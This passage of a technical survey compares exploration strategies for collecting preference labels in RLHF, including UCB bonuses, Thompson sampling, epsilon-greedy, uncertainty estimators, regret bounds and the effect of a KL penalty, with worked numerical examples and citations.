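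The loss also needs a term that keeps rewards centred on zero, which *RewardUQ* describes as crucial and often overlooked. Preference labels don't determine the absolute level of a reward, so heads can agree on every comparison and still differ by a constant. If one head scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.8 while another gives them 4.0 and 3.8, the standard deviation for A is 2.1, although both heads score A 0.2 higher than B. A bonus based on that standard deviation would reflect only the arbitrary offset. Measuring how much the difference between two responses' rewards varies across heads would also avoid the problem.

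*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) needs no separate reward model. It takes the reward implied by the policy in direct preference optimization and replaces φ with the gradient of that reward, which measures how the reward changes with a small change to each of the model's parameters. The uncertainty of a pair is the length of the difference between the two responses' gradients, again under the inverse of a matrix built from past pairs. If the reward were linear in its features, the gradient would be φ itself, so this extends the same formula to the whole network. The supporting theorem assumes a very wide, fully connected network, and Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion carries over to the transformers that language models use.

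A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, so Lin and colleagues take gradients only for LoRA adapters and compress them by random projection to 8,192 numbers, beyond which they saw no further gain. They also rescale every gradient to unit norm so that response length does not drive the choice. They contradict themselves about the direction of this bias, saying in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. Rescaling helped on long-form question answering but made little difference on summaries, whose lengths vary less.

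Each round, Lin and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. Across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, ActiveDPO led to higher average reward than random choice and two other selection methods, though in one case its lead had disappeared by the last round. The same kind of reward model produced both the labels and the final scores. One of the other methods assumes linear rewards and also never generated new responses with the updated policy, so comparing it with ActiveDPO doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure.

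No uncertainty estimator is best in general. *RewardUQ* tested models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and scored each estimator by how often it was confident and right, minus a penalty for being confident and wrong. The linear method on last-layer features came first in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the estimator.

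### Thompson sampling and pure uncertainty sampling

Other rules use the same standard errors differently. Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward model at random and acts as if it were correct. To determine how plausible each candidate model is, Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, multiply its prior probability by the probability it assigns to the labels observed so far. With an ensemble, drawing a model means picking a member at random. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) proposes having one randomly chosen member of an ensemble of language models write both responses to a prompt. Dwaracherla and colleagues got their best results from double Thompson sampling, which selects each response with the probability that it is the best one.

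Suppose the errors in the example's four estimates are independent and normally distributed. A single Thompson sampling draw then ranks C highest about 20% of the time. If the collector redraws the second response until it differs from the first, C appears in about 78% of pairs. UCB with c = 1.5 includes C in every pair until new labels arrive. Thompson sampling explores C nearly as heavily, but it also varies the pair between queries, which helps when many labels are outstanding.

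Feng and Fu note that researchers consider Thompson sampling easier to compute than UCB when the reward model is complicated. UCB has to find the highest reward that any plausible model would give, while Thompson sampling needs only one plausible model. This difference matters less with a candidate pool, because the collector can calculate a mean and a standard deviation for each of sixteen responses and add the two. Thompson sampling can also still require choosing c. Melikidze and colleagues draw each response's reward uniformly between a lower and an upper bound, and c sets the distance between them.

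Pure uncertainty sampling labels the least certain responses, regardless of their estimated quality. ActiveDPO is an example. It uses the same kind of matrix as UCB, but it isn't a form of UCB because its formula has no term for estimated reward. Suppose the pool also had a response E with an estimated reward of −3 and a standard error of 0.9. Pure uncertainty sampling would put E in the next comparison. UCB with c = 1.5 wouldn't select E, because even its upper bound, −1.65, is low. Labels on E could still improve the reward model overall, so pure uncertainty sampling makes more sense for training an accurate reward model than for finding the best responses.

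### Overconfident standard errors

UCB depends on accurate standard errors. If the reward model understated C's standard error as 0.1, UCB would compare A and B at every value of c. A larger c helps when all the standard errors are too small by the same factor, but not when the model understates the standard error of one response in particular. The second case is the harmful one because UCB then doesn't collect the labels that would reveal the mistake.

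The measurements in *RewardUQ* are moderately encouraging. Across methods, predicted win probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the upper and lower bounds by less than 1 point. The figure for the bounds is weaker evidence because the measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect score. Smaller models also tended to be overconfident when they were certain, and *RewardUQ* attributes the limited gains from larger models to greater overconfidence. All these tests used existing datasets. In a collection loop, UCB keeps selecting the responses with the highest upper bounds, and intervals that are right on average may be wrong for those responses.

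A collector can guard against this by making a small share of queries random, as epsilon-greedy does. This seems to require few queries, though it brings back some of the waste that UCB was meant to avoid.

### Bonuses for strange text

UCB gives a bonus to any response unlike the labelled data, and many such responses are unusual because they are bad. A response that switches language halfway through or repeats one sentence twenty times may have features that no labelled response has. UCB can then use labels on text that any reader would reject at a glance.

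Labels help correct this error. Once a judge has rejected a few responses that switch language, the estimate for that feature and its uncertainty both fall on every prompt. But when a model has thousands of features, responses can be strange in many separate ways, and UCB may have to test each one. The candidate pool gives more protection, since the collector can only select a response that the policy wrote. Methods that put the bonus into the training loss lack this safeguard because they change what the policy writes.

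The closest evidence comes from Melikidze and colleagues, who drew each pool from 30 language models of very different sizes. One of the rules they tested, InfoMax, selects purely by uncertainty and drifted towards small, older models, whose responses were erratic. The judge model gave its selections an average of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for random selection. UCB would have drifted somewhat less because it also counts estimated quality. A pool written by one policy would probably contain fewer bad responses.

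Other work treats uncertainty as a reason to avoid a response. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures uncertainty by the largest gap between any two members of an ensemble, and suggests discarding or penalising responses with highly uncertain rewards so that the policy doesn't learn from unreliable scores. This is compatible with the UCB bonus because the two apply at different stages. An overrated response chosen during data collection uses one label, and that label corrects the estimate. If the policy trains on the reward model's scores without a judge, the estimate stays wrong and the policy learns to produce the overrated response. So it is reasonable to add the bonus when choosing pairs and subtract it when training on the scores.

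### Near-duplicate queries in a batch

UCB has no randomness, so it makes the same kind of choice until new labels arrive. If clarifying questions are the most uncertain feature, a batch of 64 prompts may produce 64 comparisons that all test clarifying questions. The first few are useful, but the rest add less and less information and use up labels that could have tested other features.

A data matrix allows a simple fix. The matrix V depends on which pairs the collector chose, not on which responses won, so the collector can update V as soon as it selects a pair. Lin and colleagues do this within each batch of 50. In the two-feature example, a comparison that tests clarifying questions starts with an uncertainty of 0.71. Selecting one such pair lowers it to 0.58 for the next choice, and selecting eight lowers it to 0.32. By then, another feature is probably more attractive.

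This makes the standard errors too small for the rest of the batch, because the estimated rewards still depend on the old labels. To correct for this in UCB, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2014) updated the uncertainty as if the labels had arrived, left the estimates unchanged, and multiplied the bonus by a constant large enough to make up for the missing information. In the example, the uncertainty after eight selections would have to be multiplied by about 2.2 to return to its true value of 0.71. The larger bonus keeps the upper bounds valid, and the updated matrix still steers the collector away from repeats.

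Ensembles have no such shortcut, since the heads' disagreement changes only when they train on labels. The collector could instead exclude pairs whose features closely match those of a pair already in the batch. It could also use Thompson sampling with a different head for each prompt, so that the heads' disagreements spread the batch over different questions.

### The cost of computing and tuning the bonus

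The computation needed for the bonus varies widely between estimators. Small heads on a frozen network need little. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, the whole selection loop took about 32 GPU hours, compared with 600 hours to generate the responses. ActiveDPO needs much more because it runs a backward pass through the language model for every response. In the experiments above, it computed 3,000 gradients to choose 50 pairs, or 60 for each label. Lin and colleagues reply that human labels usually cost far more than computation. That holds for expert annotators, but it is less convincing when another language model gives the labels.

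Tuning c is a more serious problem. Melikidze and colleagues tried c = 1 and c = 2 for each of their selection rules, and the better value depended on both the rule and the purpose. For DeltaUCB, a rule that uses upper bounds to look for large differences in quality, c = 2 was better for training a policy and c = 1 for training a reward model. A judge model had scored every response in advance, so they could rerun the collection with new settings at no labelling cost. A team that pays people to label responses would have to buy a new set of labels for each value of c it tested.

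The four responses suggest that c need not be exact, since every value above 0.6 leads to the same pair. If c is too small, UCB makes the same choices as greedy sampling, so it does no worse. If c is far too large, the bonus outweighs the estimated reward and UCB becomes pure uncertainty sampling. With c = 10, even response E, whose estimated reward is −3, would have an upper bound of 6 and would join C in the next comparison.

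## Fewer labels or a better final model: two ways to score a strategy

How much a collector should explore depends on which losses count. A poor response shown during data collection may count because someone had to read it, or it may not matter as long as the labels lead to a good final model. Bandit theory measures losses during collection separately from losses in the final result, and a rule that keeps one low can do badly on the other.

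### Cumulative regret and simple regret

Cumulative regret adds up the quality lost while collecting data. In an ordinary bandit, where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ_t is that of the option chosen at query t, it is

R(T) = (μ* − μ_1) + (μ* − μ_2) + … + (μ* − μ_T).

A preference query uses two responses, so *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) averages their losses. If the estimated rewards of the four responses A to D are exactly right, comparing A with B gives a loss of 0.1, because A has no loss and B is worse by 0.2. Comparing A with C gives a loss of 0.25. The loss for a random pair is 0.675 on average, and about three quarters of that comes from D.

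UCB with c = 1.5 needed about 35 comparisons to determine whether C belongs in the top two, while epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 needed about 700 queries. Over those 700 queries, UCB lost about 5 more than a collector who always compares A with B, and epsilon-greedy lost about 40 more.

When this measure is applied to pairs, comparing A with itself would add no regret, but the label would carry no information. A collector who cares only about cumulative regret should therefore end up comparing good responses that are nearly the same.

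Simple regret measures only the quality of the final choice. After T queries the collector picks an option J, and the simple regret is μ* − μ_J. For a language model, this is the difference in expected reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. The number of labels needed is the smallest label budget that brings simple regret below some tolerance τ, usually with a stated probability.

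*Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls simple regret an unverifiable measure because the learner doesn't have to prove how good its choice is. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, each method had to name the best option with 95% confidence. That generally takes more labels than making a good choice, which may be all a team with a fixed label budget needs.

Low cumulative regret can always be turned into a guarantee about the final choice. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, point out that a learner can pick one of its T past choices at random as its final choice, which gives an expected simple regret of R(T)/T. If cumulative regret grows as √T, simple regret falls as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many labels. If cumulative regret grows as T^(2/3), halving simple regret takes eight times as many.

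### Who bears the cost of a poor response

Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, so every wrong choice harms someone and cumulative regret matters. When a cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, the quality of the formula it sells matters, and testing a poor formula costs no more than testing a good one.

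Paid annotation is like the cosmetics test, except when the responses contain disturbing content. A live product that asks its users to compare responses is closer to the medical trial.

Even for a live product, though, the final model can matter more. Suppose a company collects 10,000 labels from users and the trained model then writes 10 million responses. Raising that model's average reward by 0.001 adds 10,000 units of reward in total, while raising the average reward during collection by 0.1 adds only 1,000. Cumulative regret should matter more only when collection never really stops, or when a single bad response is very harmful.

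### How fast regret grows

The table gives the growth of cumulative regret after T queries, leaving out constants and, in the rows for T^(2/3) and √T, logarithmic factors.

| Rule | What it assumes | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed ε | nothing about the gaps | T |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling as 1/t | a known lower bound on the gap | ln T |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling as t^(−1/3) | nothing about the gaps | T^(2/3) |
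| UCB | a fixed set of options with fixed gaps | ln T |
| UCB | gaps of any size, or rewards linear in features | √T |

The gap is the difference in average reward between the best option and the next best. With a fixed ε, the random step loses as much reward on average at query 1,000,000 as at query 1, so regret grows in proportion to T.

Auer and colleagues proved the logarithmic rate for a falling ε. With K options and a number g no larger than the gap, they set ε at query t to cK/(g²t), where any constant c above 5 is enough. The chance of picking a worse option then falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum of these chances grows logarithmically. If g is larger than the true gap, the guarantee no longer holds. If g is much smaller, the learner explores far more than it needs to, because halving g quadruples ε.

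When the gap is unknown, ε has to balance two losses. At rate ε, each option gets about εT/K random trials, so its estimate is off by about √(K/(εT)). Greedy choices can lose about that much per query, and random choices add up to ε on average. The two losses are equal when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), which makes the total loss over T queries proportional to K^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives this result for a rate set in advance from T, with an extra logarithmic factor in ε. A collector who doesn't know the label budget can use the falling schedule in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which has the same guarantee at every query.

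UCB appears twice because it has two regret bounds. The logarithmic bound contains 1/Δ for each worse option, where Δ is how much worse it is, so the bound becomes useless as Δ approaches zero. But each pick of a worse option adds only Δ to the regret, which is little when the option is nearly as good as the best. Taking the smaller of these two limits for each option gives a bound of about √(KT ln T), whatever the gaps are. This second bound is more relevant to preference collection, where every prompt brings new responses and some will be almost equally good.

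When rewards are a weighted sum of m features, the number of features takes the place of the number of options. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that an earlier optimistic method has regret of order κm√T under Bradley-Terry labels, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)) and p is the chance that one response wins. κ is 9.5 if rewards never differ by more than 2, and 150 if they can differ by 5, because lopsided comparisons carry little information.

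*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't use optimism but also has regret of order √T, averaged over a prior distribution of possible problems. It chooses policies by expected reward plus a term for how much information the next label should provide. With a KL penalty, some methods achieve logarithmic regret.

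These rates describe the worst case as T grows, and the constants can make them uninformative at realistic label budgets. For a model with 4,096 last-layer features, which is common at around 8 billion parameters, m√T is smaller than T only after about 17 million labels, even with κ and the other constants set to 1. With fewer labels, the guarantee allows regret proportional to T, which any rule can achieve. The bound is tighter if the responses differ in only a few directions, but a team collecting 25,000 labels can't rely on it to choose a rule.

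### A case with sixteen options

Suppose there are sixteen options with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best option's reward is 0.4 higher than each of the others. A random pick loses 0.4 × 15/16 = 0.375 on average. With ε = 0.1, exploration reduces reward by an average of 0.0375 per query, or 375 over 10,000 queries.

For UCB1, the theorem of Auer and colleagues limits expected regret to

8 × Σ (ln T / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ,

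with both sums over the fifteen worse options. Here that is 300 ln T + 26, or about 2,790 after 10,000 queries. The next table adds the falling schedule with g = 0.4, for which ε is about 500/t after 500 purely random queries.

| Queries | Fixed ε = 0.1, random step only | ε = 500/t, random step only | UCB1, upper limit on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 375 | 750 | 2,790 |
| 100,000 | 3,750 | 1,180 | 3,480 |
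| 1,000,000 | 37,500 | 1,610 | 4,170 |

With fixed ε, the regret from exploration exceeds the UCB1 limit at about 92,000 queries. This doesn't show which rule does better in practice, because it compares only part of epsilon-greedy's regret with a guaranteed upper limit on UCB1's. The table leaves out the reward epsilon-greedy loses when its greedy step picks a worse option. The UCB1 limit is also very loose. At 7,000 queries, it is higher than the regret of about 2,630 from picking options at random.

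Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 how low any rule's regret can be in the long run, and this minimum, which Auer and colleagues cite, is a better benchmark for UCB1. If the best option succeeds 70% of the time and the others 30%, the minimum is about 17.7 ln T, or 163 after 10,000 queries. A rule that matched it from the start would have less regret than the random step of fixed ε after about 3,900 queries, compared with 92,000 under UCB1's guarantee. UCB1's actual regret probably lies between the minimum and the guarantee, which is too wide a range to settle the comparison.

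The falling schedule makes more random queries in total than the fixed one until about query 24,000, because it makes so many at the start. That may help explain why an earlier empirical study, cited in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), found no practical advantage in lowering ε. The cautious schedule for an unknown gap lowers ε even more slowly. With sixteen options, its rate of random queries is 25% at query 10,000 and 12% at query 100,000, compared with 5% and 0.5% for 500/t.

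### When epsilon-greedy is good enough

So far, we have treated each response as a single choice. In a conversation with several turns, the result's quality may depend on a sequence of choices, and a random change to one of them may reveal nothing. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) studies when random exploration still works in such problems.

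They define the myopic exploration gap by comparing the policy that currently looks best with policies that are truly better. For each better policy, they divide the difference in expected rewards by √M, where M measures how much weaker the evidence from random exploration is than the evidence from following the two policies directly. The gap is the largest of these values. A small improvement that exploration finds easily can therefore be more useful than a large one that it almost never finds.

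Dann and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which the learner keeps following poor policies is at most proportional to 1/gap², times factors for the length and complexity of the problem. They also construct problems where epsilon-greedy needs nearly that many rounds, so the dependence on the gap can't be improved in general.

For a single choice among K responses, M is at most K/ε, which again gives the T^(2/3) rate. With sixteen responses and ε = 0.1, this bound is 160. For a sequence of H choices, M can be as large as (K/ε)^H, because the learner may have to make the right random choice H times in a row. With the same ε and sixteen responses at each of three turns, that is about 4 million.

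Intermediate rewards can shorten these sequences. Dann and colleagues describe a grid in which the learner must make thirteen correct moves to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of attempts epsilon-greedy needs is exponential in the number of moves. Small rewards every B steps along the right path reduce the exponent from thirteen to B. But if the small rewards lead into a corner, epsilon-greedy learns to go there, and reaching the goal from the corner is again exponentially hard.

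Choosing pairs from a candidate pool for one prompt is the favourable case, with H = 1. Randomising individual tokens would be close to the worst case, because H would be the length of the response. The theorems apply only by analogy, since they assume numerical rewards instead of comparisons. They also assume a fixed ε and a family of models that contains the true values. Still, they give a reason why epsilon-greedy may suffice for single responses but fail in long conversations where only the outcome gets a label.

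### Low cumulative regret can delay the best final choice

Avoiding bad options keeps cumulative regret low, but it also means collecting little evidence about them. Bubeck and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose a rule's cumulative regret is at most proportional to some function f(T) on every problem with success-or-failure rewards. Then for any set of at least three options with different success rates below 100%, there is an order of the options for which

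expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·f(T)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the problem. For UCB, f(T) is ln T, so the right-hand side is a power of T such as T^(−3). Trying all options equally often has linear cumulative regret, and its simple regret falls exponentially.

The proof uses the possibility of extreme bad luck. Suppose the best option succeeds 70% of the time but has failed on all k of its trials so far, which has probability 0.3^k. A rule with logarithmic regret can't keep retrying an option that looks this bad, so k grows only in proportion to ln T. If k is 2 ln T, the probability of missing the best option in this way is about T^(−2.4). Sampling sixteen options uniformly would give k = T/16, and the probability would fall exponentially in T.

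By the same reasoning, epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε benefits from the random queries that make its regret linear. In the case with sixteen options, 10,000 queries at ε = 0.1 include about 1,000 random ones. If these cover the options evenly and the learner bases its final choice on them alone, the bound for uniform sampling limits expected simple regret to about 0.0003. The corresponding bound for UCB1, with the most frequently chosen option as the final choice, is lower, at 0.00004. By 20,000 queries, epsilon-greedy has the lower bound, about 0.00000001 compared with 0.00001 for UCB1.

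All these numbers are too small to matter, and Bubeck and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They describe the theorem as asymptotic and say that uniform sampling is better for large budgets, UCB is better for moderate ones, and theory is mostly inconclusive for small ones. They ran 10,000 simulations on each of two problems with twenty options. Uniform sampling sometimes did well in the first 80 queries, but UCB did better at moderate budgets. The simulations never reached the large budgets where uniform sampling is better, because simple regret there is often below computer precision.

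UCB does better at moderate budgets because it concentrates its trials. With 100 responses and 1,000 queries, uniform sampling tries each response ten times. A rule that could drop the 90 worst after three trials each could try each of the other ten 73 times. For the same reason, purely random pairs are a poor choice for paid annotation. Poor responses are no extra burden to the annotator, but labeling them leaves fewer labels for close decisions.

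Some rules are designed to get the final choice right. Successive Rejects, described in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), works in K − 1 phases and drops the option with the lowest average after each. Its simple regret falls exponentially in T/(S ln K), where S is the sum of 1/Δ² over the worse options. Like UCB, it stops querying clearly bad options, but it never returns to an option it has dropped. The popular Sequential Halving method drops half the remaining options at a time. *Revisiting Simple Regret* gives an improved analysis and shows that the method's worst-case simple regret is of order √(K/T), the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

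### How optimism changes when only the final policy counts

Successive Rejects needs options that the learner can try repeatedly, and a collection loop rarely labels the same response twice. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards are linear in features. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all labels so far.
2. Draw a random set of weights from a normal distribution that is wide in directions where the data matrix V contains little evidence.
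3. Train a policy that is nearly optimal for the drawn weights.
4. Ask for a comparison between an output of this policy and an output of the previous round's policy.

The method has two versions, which differ in where they centre the normal distribution in step 2. The version for low cumulative regret centres it on the current estimate. The version for a good final policy centres it on zero, so the drawn weights reflect only what is uncertain, not which responses seem good. After the last round, the learner averages the estimates from all rounds and trains the final policy on that average.

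In the earlier example with two features, the uncertainties were 0.10 for detail after 100 labels and 0.71 for clarifying questions after one. Assume the draws have these standard deviations and the estimated weight for asking a question is −2. If the draws are centred on the estimate, the weight for questions is positive about once in 400 rounds, so the policies almost never ask one. If they are centred on zero, it is positive half the time and usually much larger in size than the weight for detail. Successive policies then often differ in whether they ask a question, so comparing them tests whether asking is better.

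The draw is a random substitute for UCB's bonus. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that in each round it is at least as optimistic as the upper confidence bound with a probability of at least about 8.6%, which is enough for their guarantees. They use it because maximising a bonus over all possible policies is computationally intractable in general reinforcement learning. A collector choosing from sixteen candidate responses doesn't have that problem and could make the same change directly. It would rank responses by estimated reward plus bonus for low cumulative regret, or by the bonus alone, which is pure uncertainty sampling, for a better final policy.

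The cumulative regret of the first version is of order √(κm³T), up to logarithmic factors, and the simple regret of the second is of order √(κm³/T). Dividing the first rate by T gives the second, so picking a policy at random from the rounds of the first version has the same guarantee. The proven rates therefore don't show that ignoring estimated reward produces a better final model. The second version adds a guarantee for one specific policy, but its cumulative regret may grow linearly. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm can achieve both goals.

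If the learner can skip labels, neither kind of regret measures how many it uses. Another version of the method gathers pairs without labelling them until the determinant of V, a summary of the information collected, has grown by a fixed factor. It then labels the pairs that would increase the determinant most. In the two-feature example, the determinant is 101 × 2 = 202. A pair that differs in asking a question would raise it to 303, while a pair that differs in detail would raise it only to 204. This version worsens the regret guarantee by a constant factor, but annotators can label each batch in parallel.

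In the worst case this saves little, because any method with regret of order √T needs a number of labels proportional to T. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the regret version by balancing a pole on a simulated cart, computing preferences from the task's reward. Selecting pairs this way gave the best performance of their three variants with far fewer labels.

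## Does the KL penalty make deliberate exploration unnecessary?

Epsilon-greedy and UCB keep a collector from neglecting responses that early labels underrated. Wu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty already largely prevents this neglect. They prove that, with the penalty, the cumulative regret of greedy sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of labels T. Without a penalty, no rule can guarantee regret below order √T when the gaps in quality between responses are unknown. But their greedy method is very different from taking the two highest-scoring responses in a pool, and its guarantee weakens exponentially as the penalty is reduced.

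### How far the best policy can move

Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(η r(y)), where η = 1/β. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then exp(η r(y)) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does the normalizing constant. The best policy's probability for any response therefore differs from the reference policy's by at most a factor of e^η.

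This also holds for the policy that is optimal under a mistaken reward estimate, as long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1. So a collector who always samples from the policy that currently looks best still has some chance of sampling any response that the reference policy can produce.

The table shows how much protection this gives for the four responses A to D. Their estimated rewards, rescaled so that A has 1 and D has 0, are 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0. The reference policy is assumed to write each response 25% of the time. The last column shows how often the policy would write C if unlucky labels had pushed C's estimate down to 0.

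| η | e^η | A | B | C | D | C after bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 33% | 30% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 39% | 32% | 24% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 148 | 53% | 32% | 15% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

At η = 1, the policy still writes C in one draw out of seven after the bad luck, so new labels soon correct the mistake. At η = 10, it writes C about once in 30,000 draws.

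The row for η = 2 matches the earlier figures for Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1, because the rescaling halved the gaps between rewards. The match is exact because the best policy under a KL penalty is Boltzmann exploration with temperature β, applied to responses generated by the reference policy.

### Why small mistakes cost so little

The logarithm arises because the penalty also makes regret near the best policy depend on the square of the error in the estimated rewards. Regret in this theory is the shortfall in the penalised objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty.

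Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, but the estimated difference has the right size and the wrong sign. Without a penalty, the collector always picks the worse response and loses 0.1. With the penalty and η = 1, the mistaken policy produces the worse response 52.5% of the time when 47.5% would be best, and loses 0.005. If the true and estimated differences are both halved, the loss without a penalty halves to 0.05, while the loss with the penalty falls to a quarter of its previous value, 0.00125.

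Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√t after t labels. Over T labels, the sum of the errors then grows as √T, while the sum of their squares grows as ln T. For 25,000 labels, 1/√t adds up to about 316 and 1/t to about 11. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, explain that earlier analyses dropped the KL terms partway through the proof, so they summed the errors rather than their squares and got only the √T rate.

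### The algorithm and its guarantee

The method of Wu and colleagues starts with the reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt. Take the first response from the current policy and the second from the reference policy.
2. Ask a judge which response is better.
3. Fit a reward function to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Make the current policy the one that would be best under the KL penalty if this reward function were correct.

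Nothing here requires a standard error or a confidence bound. For Bradley-Terry labels, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

regret after T labels = O(e^η · d · log(N T / δ)).

N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The eluder dimension d measures how often new queries can give results that earlier ones didn't predict. It is the largest total that any sequence of queries can reach when each query adds its squared uncertainty given the queries before it, capped at 1. For a reward that is linear in m features, this uncertainty is essentially the one UCB uses, and each feature adds about ln T to d. With one feature and 25,000 labels, d is about 11.

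The full proof shows that the O(·) hides a constant of 4η·e^(2η+1), which is 80 at η = 1 and 1.2 million at η = 5. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, 25,000 labels and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm is 20. For a reward with a single feature, the bound per query is then about 0.7 at η = 1 and about 10,000 at η = 5. A query can't lose more than 2 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative at η = 5.

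Wu and colleagues also cover general preferences, which may be cyclic. The best policy is then the equilibrium of a two-player game in which both players are subject to the KL penalty. The constant for this case contains e^(9η) and is already about 130,000 at η = 1.

Regret in these theorems counts only the current policy's response and ignores the reference policy's. This is reasonable for paid annotation, but in a live product users would read both responses. In the four-response example with η = 10, the reference policy's penalised value is 0.24 below the best, so counting both responses equally would add about 0.12 to the regret of every query. Total regret would then grow in proportion to T.

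### What a bonus adds

Zhao and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret for a UCB method. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to every estimated reward before computing the policy, and its regret is of order η · d · log(N T / δ), without the exponential factor. They assume that the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for one response, but say the results extend readily to comparisons.

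Both proofs bound the loss at each query by η times an average squared error, but they average over different policies. Without a bonus, the average is over a policy somewhere between the current one and the best one. The collector never sampled from that policy, and converting the average to one over the current policy introduces a factor of up to e^(2η). With a bonus, the estimates are too high for every response (with high probability), and Zhao and colleagues show that the average can then be over the current policy itself.

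In the example, the dangerous error is underrating C, because the policy then writes C too rarely to collect the labels that would correct it. An exploration bonus turns errors into overestimates, which new labels soon correct because the policy writes overrated responses more often.

Whether greedy sampling really pays an exponential price is an open question. Wu and colleagues say that the extra factor may come from their proof. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, re-analyse greedy sampling and remove a different factor, the eluder dimension. With numerical rewards, their bound is of order

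η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N T / δ),

and they extend the result to comparisons. All the policies that greedy sampling could use are within a factor of e^(2η) of one another, so old data from any of them is informative about what the current one needs. That makes it unnecessary to track how surprising each new query is.

The greedy bound still contains an exponential in η, so which bound is lower depends on the strength of the penalty. For a reward with m features, d is about m ln T, so if we ignore constants, the greedy bound is lower than the KL-UCB bound when e^(2η) is less than m. With 4,096 features, this means η below about 4.2. With sixteen unrelated options, where the number of options replaces m, it means η below about 1.4. Wang and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under a strong penalty and a bonus has the better one as the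 penalty weakens. Both bounds are upper limits, so either method could do much better in practice.

Some growth in regret with η is unavoidable. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that with K unrelated options, no rule can guarantee regret below order η K ln T, and that a version of KL-UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. The bound applies only while η is at most about √(T/K), which is 40 for sixteen options and 25,600 queries. Beyond that, regret grows as √(KT) regardless of η, as it does without a penalty. The example with two responses changes in the same way, and at η = 100 the mistaken policy loses almost exactly 0.1.

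### A strong penalty also limits the goal

The factor e^η limits how much the policy can raise the probability of good responses, as well as how much it can lower the probability of any response. Suppose the reference policy produces a very good kind of response 1% of the time. At η = 1, the best policy produces it at most 2.7% of the time. If this kind has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the best policy produces it 60% of the time at η = 5 and 99.5% of the time at η = 10. So greedy sampling has its strongest guarantee when the final model is meant to stay almost the same as the reference policy.

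Regret under the penalty doesn't include this lost reward, because it compares a policy with the best penalised policy. In the four-response example with η = 1, the best penalised policy has zero regret, even though its average reward is 0.79 and always writing A would earn 1. Ji and colleagues warn that logarithmic regret under the penalty might not imply low ordinary regret. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts the greedy bound into a bound on ordinary regret for one family of preference models. Any such conversion has to account for the reward lost to the penalty, which can be as much as (1/η) · ln(1/p) if the reference policy writes the best response with probability p. For p = 1% and η = 10, this is 0.46.

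The figures so far assume rewards between 0 and 1. For a wider range, the exponent is η times the range. The four original rewards ran from −1 to 1, so with β = 0.1 the exponent would be 20 and the factor about 485 million. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* calls a coverage bound of the same exponential form trivial.

There is another reason to doubt that the theorem settles how to collect labels. Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a fixed dataset. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, the final policy's loss after m labels is at most

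6η · e^(2η+1) · log(N / δ) / m.

With the same 25,000 labels and 1,000 reward functions, this is 0.05 at η = 1. The corresponding figure for the collection loop was higher, at 0.7 per query, because that bound contains d. By this reasoning, a penalty strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary would make the loop unnecessary too. But in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, the model that never refreshed its responses finished far behind the others. The worst-case guarantee doesn't reflect whatever the loop gained there, and it could also fail to reflect the gain from a bonus.

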